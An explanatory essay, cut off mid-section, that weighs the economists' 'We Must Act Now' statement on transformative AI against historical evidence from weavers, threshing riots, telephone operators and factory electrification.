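# Will advanced AI upend society? Historical analogies, present evidence, and whether to prepare for distant scenarios now

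## What is being predicted, and how evidence could bear on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computing techniques for doing work that otherwise takes human thought, such as reading documents, planning and writing software. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how far it will change society. Some expect, within years or a few decades, an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the shift from hand production to steam power and factories that began in eighteenth-century Britain. Others expect something more like electrification, which eventually changed nearly every trade but gave people decades to adjust.

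"We Must Act Now", a very short public statement, contains most of what is in dispute. Four economists released it on 13 July 2026: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job losses among the risks and large gains in living standards among the opportunities. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI toward complementing people.

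More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within the week the number was approaching 2,000 (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*), and the signatories included people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson. Some signatories have a stake in the matter. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both signed (The Next Web, *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*), and Korinek is on leave from Virginia to head Anthropic's work on the economics of advanced AI (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). Others had long doubted Silicon Valley's warnings about jobs, notably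 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics.

Such a wide group could agree partly because the text is vague, running to 88 words and naming no policy. Brynjolfsson wanted economists and policymakers to take the possible disruption more seriously, and one of his highest priorities is better data, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further than the text, calling a drastic transformation "highly plausible" in a comment quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Acemoglu signed while still doubting that AI will move as fast as its promoters expect. The signatures are therefore decent evidence that economists have become more worried, but a poor guide to what will happen to the economy.

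### Four claims in one statement

The text runs together four claims that need different evidence:

1. AI may become far more capable within about ten years.
2. The economic change that follows could exceed the Industrial Revolution.
3. That change could come in a vastly shorter time.
4. People must act now.

Each of them can be true while the next is false.

AI could become far more capable without greatly changing the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) all expected AI to far exceed present systems by 2030. Many of the economists nevertheless predicted that US output and employment would stay close to their historical trends. Karpf, a critic of the industry, accepts in *On the strategic function of anodyne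 statements* that the newest models can do far more than last year's, but calls the wholesale transformation of the economy "a fairy tale".

The economist Ben Jones offers a reason why AI's effects might lag behind its capabilities. Even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people to adopt the results, so the slowest step would set the pace. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, three of the statement's four organisers, acknowledge these bottlenecks, the main obstacle to their own scenario, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which describes them as a recurring theme of the research they collected.

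A change could also be enormous and slow. The British Industrial Revolution took about a century, from the mid-1700s to the mid-1800s. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that AI may take time to play out, as earlier transformational technologies did. The ten years in the statement's opening sentence apply to what AI can do, and the signatories put no number on how long the economy would take to change. In the press release, however, Korinek contrasted the decades that societies had to adapt to steam, electricity and computers with the "few years" that AI may allow. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), McAfee agrees with his long-time co-author Brynjolfsson about the size of the change but disagrees with him about its speed.

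Finally, even if a change is both large and fast, acting early may not be wise. Early action helps only if somebody can tell now which measures would do good. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks nobody can, which is largely why he refused to sign, as he explains in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. Early action could mean paying for better statistics, which commits a government to very little, or steering the technology, which commits it to a view of which AI systems are good for workers.

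Evidence against a fast transformation weakens the case for acting now but doesn't settle it. A person who thinks rapid transformation unlikely may still want to prepare for it if the harm would be great and the institutions needed would take a long time to set up and get working. Acemoglu's signature is an example.

The signatories also wrote "may" and "could" at every step, and hardly any observation could refute a claim that something could happen. It is more useful to ask how probable it is. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could bring much faster growth, greater wealth inequality and a large fall in the share of people in work. Someone who accepts that estimate can agree with every "could" in the statement and still expect that none of it will happen.

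### What counts as transformative

The statement's authors speak of "transformative AI", a term that goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

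- It could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

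The definition is based on AI's effects, unlike that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary, and the one Karnofsky cited was stricter, requiring a machine able to perform *any* intellectual task that a human being can. AI could transform society without being general, for example by speeding up one or two crucial sciences while remaining poor at everything else. If Jones is right about bottlenecks, AI could also be general for some time before it transformed much.

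The statement's organisers changed the meaning of "transformative AI" when they adopted the term in 2024. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) credits Karnofsky with a definition that requires the transition to happen over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions, but his 2016 wording has no such condition. An AI-driven industrial revolution that took a century would therefore be transformative under Karnofsky's definition but not under the later one. Karnofsky's version is better for weighing evidence because it leaves speed as a separate question.

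Readers have tended to make the opposite mistake and imagine something too small. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who met the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew the organisation's work, though he bases this on conversations, not a survey. He suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was partly to blame, since people who use that phrase usually mean a much smaller change. To correct the misunderstanding, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. On these charts, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than the change around any other event, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and what people call the second and third industrial revolutions.

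*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tries to remove the ambiguity by separating three levels of change. At every level the change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the money. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

The lowest level on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale is *narrowly transformative* AI, which would permanently change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war between great powers. They thought that existing AI might already do this through mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones. *Transformative* AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *Radically transformative* AI would also change the long-run trend in measures of human progress,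 as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

Their middle level thus has the name that Karnofsky gave to the top one, so two people can agree that AI will be "transformative" while one is thinking of electric light and the other of the end of farming life. People who expect another electrification and people who expect another Industrial Revolution disagree about which of these two levels AI will reach, and how quickly.

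### Distant in time and distant in kind

People often call such scenarios distant, which can mean either that they are many years off or that nothing like them has happened before, so nobody has a memory or routine to judge them by. The pension of a worker who is twenty today is distant only in the first sense, because it will fall due in the 2070s but pensions are familiar. Advanced AI may be the opposite case, unprecedented but only a few years away. Agrawal and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies have suggested that systems matching human intelligence could arrive in less than five years.

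At a Stanford conference in September 2025, the organisers asked economists to "suspend disbelief" and assume, for the sake of analysis, that AI would soon amount to millions of systems, each at least as capable as the brightest people in almost every field and working ten to a hundred times faster. The economists had no past economy of that kind to study.

If the event is merely years away, waiting does little harm and brings information, but if the event is strange, the information may not come in time because we may not recognize the early signs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise the possibility that a radical transformation might arrive without smaller ones before it to serve as a warning. They also point out that the invention of nuclear weapons did not lead, at least directly, to any broader transformation, so a dramatic change in one domain does not prove that a general one will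 follow.

### The economic terms

Most of the economic argument starts from the *task*, a single piece of work within a job. An insurance clerk reads claim forms, checks them against the policy, telephones customers and judges disputed cases. If software takes over reading the forms, the clerk's job still exists, but the firm may need fewer clerks. Economists call the loss of work to machines *displacement*. The opposite is *reinstatement*, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. An insurer reinstates some labour if it hires people to investigate claims that its software wrongly refused.

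Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, makes it hard to say how much work machines have taken over. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed, as a benchmark for advanced AI, the ability to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the tasks people do change over time. They point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did for a living in 1800, yet most adults still work. The benchmark measures only displacement, but what happens to workers also depends on how quickly new tasks appear and whether AI can do those too.

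A *general-purpose technology*, such as steam power, electricity or the computer, has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Its benefits depend on *diffusion*, the spread of the technology into actual use, which includes slowly reorganising work around it. An impressive technology can therefore have little visible effect on the economy until it has spread. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that optimism about a new technology is consistent with disappointing statistics, and that economists should expect both while firms are restructuring.

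Two measures show how workers fare overall. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If new machines raise output to 120 while wages stay at 60, the labour share drops from 60% to 50%, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. The *labour force participation rate* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, about 62% in the United States. It can show job losses that the unemployment rate misses, because unemployment counts only people still looking for work. Take 100 adults, of whom 60 work and two are looking for work. If seven lose their jobs and give up looking, participation falls from 62% to 55%, while unemployment rises only from 3.2% to 3.6%.

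Brynjolfsson and colleagues list both measures among the indicators economists should watch, along with wages and productivity (output per unit of input). They expect that no single number will mark the moment of transformation. Others have proposed a threshold of at least 30% annual growth in real output, roughly ten times the industrial-age average.

### How to test a historical analogy

Much of the debate relies on comparisons with the past. Anyone who argues this way should explain which features AI shares with the earlier case, which outcome follows from those features, and which difference could invalidate the inference.

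Like electricity, AI has many uses, can keep improving for a long time and depends on people redesigning their work. Someone arguing from this comparison would infer that the change will take decades and that workers will have time to move into new jobs. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI, because it plugs into existing information technology, could bring about a change the size of electrification much faster, and that employers might then fail to find new uses for labour as quickly as they did before. Whether this difference defeats the inference depends on what slowed electrification. AI will spread faster if the slow part was building power stations and laying wires, but existing computers may save little time if it was reorganising factories.

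People also compare AI with the Industrial Revolution because in both, machines take over something that nearly every trade requires, muscle power then and thinking now. They infer that AI will bring a lasting rise in the rate of growth. But historians do not agree that any single technology, even the steam engine, caused the Industrial Revolution. It seems to have come from a cluster of inventions acting together with social conditions, so one invention alone might not have a similar effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer that AI may be less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them.

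A difference between two cases weakens an analogy only if it affects the mechanism behind the outcome. For example, steam engines burned coal and AI runs on computer chips, but we can't infer anything about jobs or wages from that difference.

### The evidence available

Five kinds of evidence bear on the statement's claims, and none of them bears on all four.

- **Historical cases** show what happened to workers when machines took their tasks, and how large and how fast earlier transformations were. They bear on size and speed, as far as the analogies hold.
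- **Economic models** work out what greater capability would do to output, wages and jobs under stated assumptions. They connect the claim about capability to the claim about size.
- **Labour-market data** record what AI has done to employment so far. Because of diffusion, calm figures count less against a coming transformation than they seem to.
- **Forecasts**, read together with the record of earlier ones, bear on when AI might reach a given ability and how far to trust anybody's date.
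- **Experiments and surveys** test how people weigh near effects against long trajectories. They cannot reveal what AI will do, but they help to explain why the public and policymakers might misjudge it.

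## Historical cases: what happened to workers when machines took their tasks

Machines have taken over people's tasks many times, and in a few cases historians can trace what happened to the workers. The effects often differ for the people who lost their trade, the young people who would otherwise have entered it, and employment as a whole, so it helps to consider each separately. Four well-documented cases are British cotton weaving, the stagnation of British wages before about 1840, threshing on English farms, and the American telephone exchange.

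### The handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn on a loom. Inventors mechanised spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) collect in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*.

People who had spun at home lost that income, but many became weavers, because cheap yarn increased the demand for weaving and almost anyone could learn to weave at home with little money. In the good years between 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reputedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Crowds had attacked spinning machines in 1779, but the attacks did not last, and many economists of the time concluded that machinery would always do workers this little harm.

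The factory power loom permanently ended handloom weavers' prosperity. In the first decade of the 1800s it was hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, about 14,000 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, even though by then weavers reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The witnesses were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic observers described the same decline.

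Acemoglu and Johnson reprint the statistician George Wood's estimates of how many people worked in the industry, in thousands:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108 | 60 | 168 |
| 1806 | 184 | 90 | 274 |
| 1820 | 240 | 126 | 366 |
| 1833 | 213 | 208 | 421 |
| 1847 | 53 | 277 | 330 |
| 1862 | 3 | 452 | 455 |

Power looms cannot have caused the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay. Weavers' earnings had roughly halved by 1806, when factories did almost no weaving, and handloom weavers still outnumbered factory weavers by more than twenty to one in 1820. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall, since the trade was easy to enter and kept attracting people while its pay fell. Mechanisation then ruled out a recovery. Spinning machines had drawn people into handloom weaving about a generation before power looms destroyed the trade.

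Few weavers could leave the trade. Until the 1820s the factories were not growing fast enough to employ them, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Mill owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers refused factory work even where it paid better. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* describes the life they would have given up, in which the household worked together, chose its hours and could talk and sing at the loom.

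Many of the next generation went into the mills. Factory workers earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820, and their wages, adjusted for prices, rose little until about 1850. Employment in cotton grew by two-thirds between 1806 and 1862, but fell by about a fifth between 1833 and 1847 as hand weaving died out.

### Luddites, Peterloo and the vote

The Luddites are the best-remembered opponents of textile machinery, though most of them did not weave cotton. Between 1811 and 1816, bands of workers broke machines at night, claiming to follow a mythical General Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they were stocking knitters, who objected less to a new invention than to employers who used wide knitting frames to make shoddy goods and undercut pay rates. In Yorkshire they were croppers, skilled finishers of woollen cloth whom shearing machines did replace. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power-loom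 factories. The government sent in thousands of troops, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and a special court at York had seventeen men hanged in January 1813.

Weavers had no peaceful way to press their case. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law barred workers from bargaining together. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighbouring mill, and no official stopped them. Demands for better pay turned into demands for the vote. In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for political reform, and cavalry charged the crowd. Up to eighteen people died and hundreds were injured, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* The immediate result of the "Peterloo Massacre" was more repression.

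Reform came later. Manchester gained its first seats in Parliament in 1832, and the Factory Act of 1833 limited child labour, with inspectors to enforce the limits. A weaver who was thirty in 1806, when pay was still 20 shillings, was in his late fifties by then. He probably still could not vote, because the 1832 reform gave the vote mainly to men with property.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, had expected machines to benefit everyone. He reasoned that an employer who needed fewer workers in one trade would still have the same capital and use it to hire people in another. In 1819, as a new member of Parliament, he told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew this view in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

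Ricardo's argument rests on an invented example. A capitalist owns £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which covers the next year's wages and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. The capitalist takes the usual £2,000 and is no poorer, because the machine counts as part of the capital. But only £5,500 is left to pay wages, down from £13,000, so many of the workers lose their jobs. Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

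He did not think the harm had to last, because cheaper goods would let owners save more and eventually hire more, and because inventions came gradually in practice. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Capital invested in machinery at home would always employ some workers, he wrote, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

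Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, so he knew that many workers could not live on their wages. This is plausible, but nobody has found the moment when he changed his view, and his chapter on machinery doesn't mention handloom weavers. Its reasoning also resembles an argument that the economist John Barton put to him in 1817, which he rejected at the time.

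Acemoglu and Johnson argue that employers base pay on how much one more worker would add, which can fall even as output per worker rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and a machine then lets two people make 200. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 100, but a third person would add almost nothing. In their view, wages recover only if cheaper cloth brings in enough new business, other industries expand, or employers create new tasks for people. Even then, workers need some bargaining power to get a share of the gains.

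### Engels' pause

While the weavers lost, most other workers gained little for about sixty years, a whole working lifetime. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's industrial towns in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) quotes Allen's figures, which show that output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12% between 1780 and 1840. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by about 90% and real wages by about 123%.

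In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen argues that wages lagged behind productivity in the first half of the nineteenth century because capital was scarce. In his account, technical change raised the demand for capital, and the people who saved enough to supply it lived off property. The rate of profit doubled in that period, and profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of wages and rents. The owners invested much of what they gained. After the middle of the century, wages grew in line with productivity.

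Other historians dispute the wage figures, mostly because they disagree about prices rather than what employers paid. Gregory Clark finds that real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, compared with 25% in Allen's series and 21% in Charles Feinstein's. They differ partly because Feinstein assumed that bread and flour took about 30% of a working family's budget, while Clark at first assumed 18.5%, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Clark later dropped the pamphlet and raised his figure, but the two sides still use different prices for bread. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's series. Even Clark finds hardly any rise before the 1810s, so his figures show a shorter pause that still lasted a generation.

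In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) raises a more serious objection. He accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers do not mainly buy what they make. Suppose a worker earns six pence a day making ten yards of cloth that sell for ten pence. A machine then doubles output, and the price of cloth halves. The day's cloth still sells for ten pence and the worker still earns six, so labour's share stays at 60%. The wage now buys twice as much cloth, but a family that spends most of its money on food is hardly better off.

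If Crafts is right, Engels' pause is poor evidence that labour-saving machines move income from workers to owners. War, bad weather and a fast-growing population also put pressure on living standards by making food more expensive. The pause still shows that a country can industrialise for decades before most families can buy much more.

Wage figures also don't measure living conditions. Bradford grew from 29,000 people to 77,000 between 1801 and 1831, and Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851. Sewers and clean water did not keep up. In parts of Manchester 7,095 people shared 33 privies, and cholera and typhoid spread. But the movement to towns kept people in work. Britain had no mass unemployment in these decades, and other industries took on workers as farming's share of jobs shrank.

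Historians also differ over why the pause ended. Allen credits investment, which would have raised wages in time without anybody planning it. Acemoglu and Johnson point to new tasks in railways, engineering, maintenance and office work, which became widespread after about 1850, and to the growth of voting rights and trade unions. They stress that people chose these things and could have chosen otherwise. All of these changes came within a few decades of each other, so we cannot tell from the wage series alone which explanation is right. The pause was not unique if *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) is right that average real wages in Britain and the United States have also been flat since the 1970s.

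### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing means beating grain loose from its husks. English farm labourers did it by hand through the winter, when there was little other work, and it could bring in half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers began buying such machines in larger numbers after 1810. Horse-driven machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-driven ones about tenfold.

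In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. Over the next two years more than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They also burned farm buildings, drove out the overseers who handed out poor relief, and sent landlords threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". The army put the riots down and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people and shipped nearly 500 to Australia. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) gives a short account.

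The riots had other possible causes, including a bad harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, and the enclosure of common land that poor families had relied on. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, identified threshing machines from advertisements in sixty regional newspapers and from official farm surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others. Winter unemployment was also higher where machines had spread, at 7.6% against 5.5%, while summer unemployment was the same.

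Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment, because early machines were profitable only for wheat and a parish's soil influenced whether its farmers grew it. Parishes whose soil favoured the machines had more riots. By this method, each extra machine led to more than six additional riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. A difference that large makes the exact number hard to trust. If soil affected unrest in some other way, for example because wheat farms hired more winter labour, the estimate would wrongly include that effect.

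The machines made riots more likely, but they were far from the whole cause. Only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, and roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine. The true share of rioting parishes without machines was lower, because newspaper advertisements would have missed many machines. Enclosure appears to have increased the machines' effect on rioting. Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because labourers there could leave for other work.

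The labourers who lost their winter threshing suffered from the change, and the rioters suffered most. Farm wages stayed at about 22 pence a day from the 1820s to the 1850s. In 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher, so that able-bodied people were supposed to get help only by entering a workhouse. Caprettini and Voth cite research crediting the riots with opening a period of political reform, but the reform of 1832 did not give farm labourers the vote. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that for decades afterwards, farmers in the riot areas adopted less new technology and inventors there patented less. The abstract of the published article does not mention that finding, so it deserves less weight.

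In the long run, people who might have worked on farms found work elsewhere. The same thing later happened on a much larger scale in the United States, where farming employed about four in ten workers in 1900 and about one in fifty by 2000, while total employment grew several times over.

### Telephone operators

The American telephone exchange is the best of the four cases for separating the effects on workers who lost their jobs from the effects on those who came after. Early telephone calls went through an operator, who connected two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began installing equipment that let callers dial for themselves. A city usually switched over in a few minutes, on a date announced in advance, and most of its operators' jobs disappeared.

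Cities switched to dial at different times, partly by chance. The mill towns of Lawrence and Lowell in Massachusetts are ten miles apart, but Lawrence switched in 1924 and Lowell in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used such differences to compare 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. Individual operators were hard to trace from one census to the next because most women changed their surnames when they married, so they used a genealogy website on which people have linked the records of their own ancestors. They then compared about 27,000 operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

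Ten years after a switch, women who had been telephone operators were about a third less likely to be doing the job than they would otherwise have been. Those over 25, who were most likely to have made a career of it, were also about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still worked had moved into occupations that typically paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later the telephone company had taken back 18 and another 33 had found work elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

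**The next generation.** The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, yet young women in those cities were just as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, or waitresses, which paid less. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, ended up in slightly worse-paid occupations on average. The estimate of no change in employment has a margin of error about as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The wage data are even more limited, and the study could have missed a fall in wages of up to 10%.

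**Total employment.** Feigenbaum and Gross looked for the reason employment held up after a switch. Cheaper calls cannot explain it, because telephone rates usually rose. The best clue is that most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. That fits the idea that employers invent new uses for workers who become available, though the pattern did not appear for waitresses. Employment did fall after a switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and young women did worse in cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly hired men.

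The automation of telephone exchanges did not lead to anything like the Swing riots. Telephone companies asked local businesses to hire the operators they let go. Up to 40% of operators left each year anyway, so much of the job loss fell on women who would otherwise have been hired later. Operators also made up only about 2% of working women.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

The most important thing AI has in common with the power loom, the threshing machine and the dial telephone is that it can do some of people's paid work for less money. In the past, people moved to other tasks, and total employment recovered or never fell. Anyone who expects AI to cause permanent mass unemployment has to explain why this would not happen again.

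The same cases give good reason to worry about the transition. The new tasks went mostly to different people from those who had lost the old ones. The older operators stopped working or took worse jobs, while their successors learned to type. The weavers' trade took about half a century to disappear, and most weavers grew poorer. Owners, customers and later generations received the gains, and nobody compensated the workers who lost out.

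That worry is weaker today because workers in rich countries can vote and join unions, and most can claim unemployment benefits, none of which a weaver could do in 1819. In a post for the LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that governments should strengthen welfare and alternative employment rather than slow down technology.

Displaced workers coped best where other work was growing, such as weaving for the spinners, factory work for some farm labourers and office work for the young women who would have been telephone operators. AI may differ by affecting many kinds of work at once. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate that it may affect as many as 40% of jobs, according to Knowable Magazine, although that includes jobs AI improves as well as jobs it replaces. If offices, shops and call centres all cut staff together, the people who lose their jobs will have fewer places to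 find new ones.

In every one of these cases, people moved to tasks that machines could not yet do. A dial exchange could connect a call but could not take a doctor's notes, and a threshing machine was no use in a cotton mill. When the workers' new trade was later mechanized too, as weaving was after former spinners took it up, that required a separate invention, the power loom, and decades of improvement. The most important difference with advanced AI is that a general system might learn a new task about as soon as an employer thought of it. Reinstatement would then do little for people, because the machine would do the new work.

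None of the four cases includes a machine that could do all the work people do, so they can't tell us what would happen to employment if one arrived. Ricardo knew that his optimism about the long run depended on machines always needing people. In a letter of June 1821 he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. Korinek, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", makes the same point about AGI, which he thinks could leave people few economic roles. He expects them to keep an advantage for a while in work that depends on human contact, such as psychotherapy, childcare and religious counselling. The four cases offer no evidence on how many people such work could employ, or at what wage.

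## Historical cases: how fast and how large past transformations were

The electrification of American factories is the most useful case for judging how quickly a technology changes a whole economy. The fate of weavers and telephone operators shows neither the speed nor the size of such a change. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the factory case famous in 1990 with his article "The Dynamo and the Computer". A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity, but David used the word for the whole system of generators and motors.

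### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

In 1880 a typical factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of the building, and leather belts from the shafts drove the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. When a shaft broke, everyone in the room stopped work. Fire could also spread between floors through the holes cut for the belts.

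American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, they just replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Such a mill could draw power from a distant waterfall, but its shafts, belts, rows of machines and working methods stayed the same.

In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors. Managers could shut down one department and leave the rest running. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of total costs.

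The large gains came when engineers removed the shafts and put a motor on every machine, a system called unit drive. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But engineers could now arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and light the room properly. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, since the roof no longer held up tons of shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from early adopters, who may not have been typical.

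Engineers therefore knew about the main benefit by 1901, but unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s. One reason was that toolmakers still designed most machines for belts. Another was the supply of electricity, since in 1909 factories generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and utilities became the larger source only in the following decade. The real price of electricity fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902 and by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920, as David reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

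Old factories were probably the biggest obstacle. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing. AcaWiki's summary of the 1990 article *The dynamo and the computer* instead attributes the delay to managers' habits of mind, because they had always had one big engine and so bought one big motor. The difference matters for AI because a firm can copy a competitor's idea within a year or two, but its buildings may take decades to wear out.

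Devine's figures show how late the gains came:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the 1910s and by 72% in the 1920s. David and Wright use a broader measure, *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few separate inventions.

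Those industries shared other changes besides electrification. Mass immigration from Europe stopped with the First World War, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading, and firms were building new plants. David and Wright think these changes combined with electric motors to produce the surge. If they are right, electrification alone would have produced a smaller or later surge.

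### Steam, computers and the usual delay

Economists estimate how much a technology adds to national growth by *growth accounting*, which multiplies the growth rate of an input, such as computers, by the share of national income it earns. Daniel Sichel did this for American computers between 1987 and 1993. Hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned about 0.9% of income, while software grew by about 15% a year and earned about 0.7%. By this method, they together added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth.

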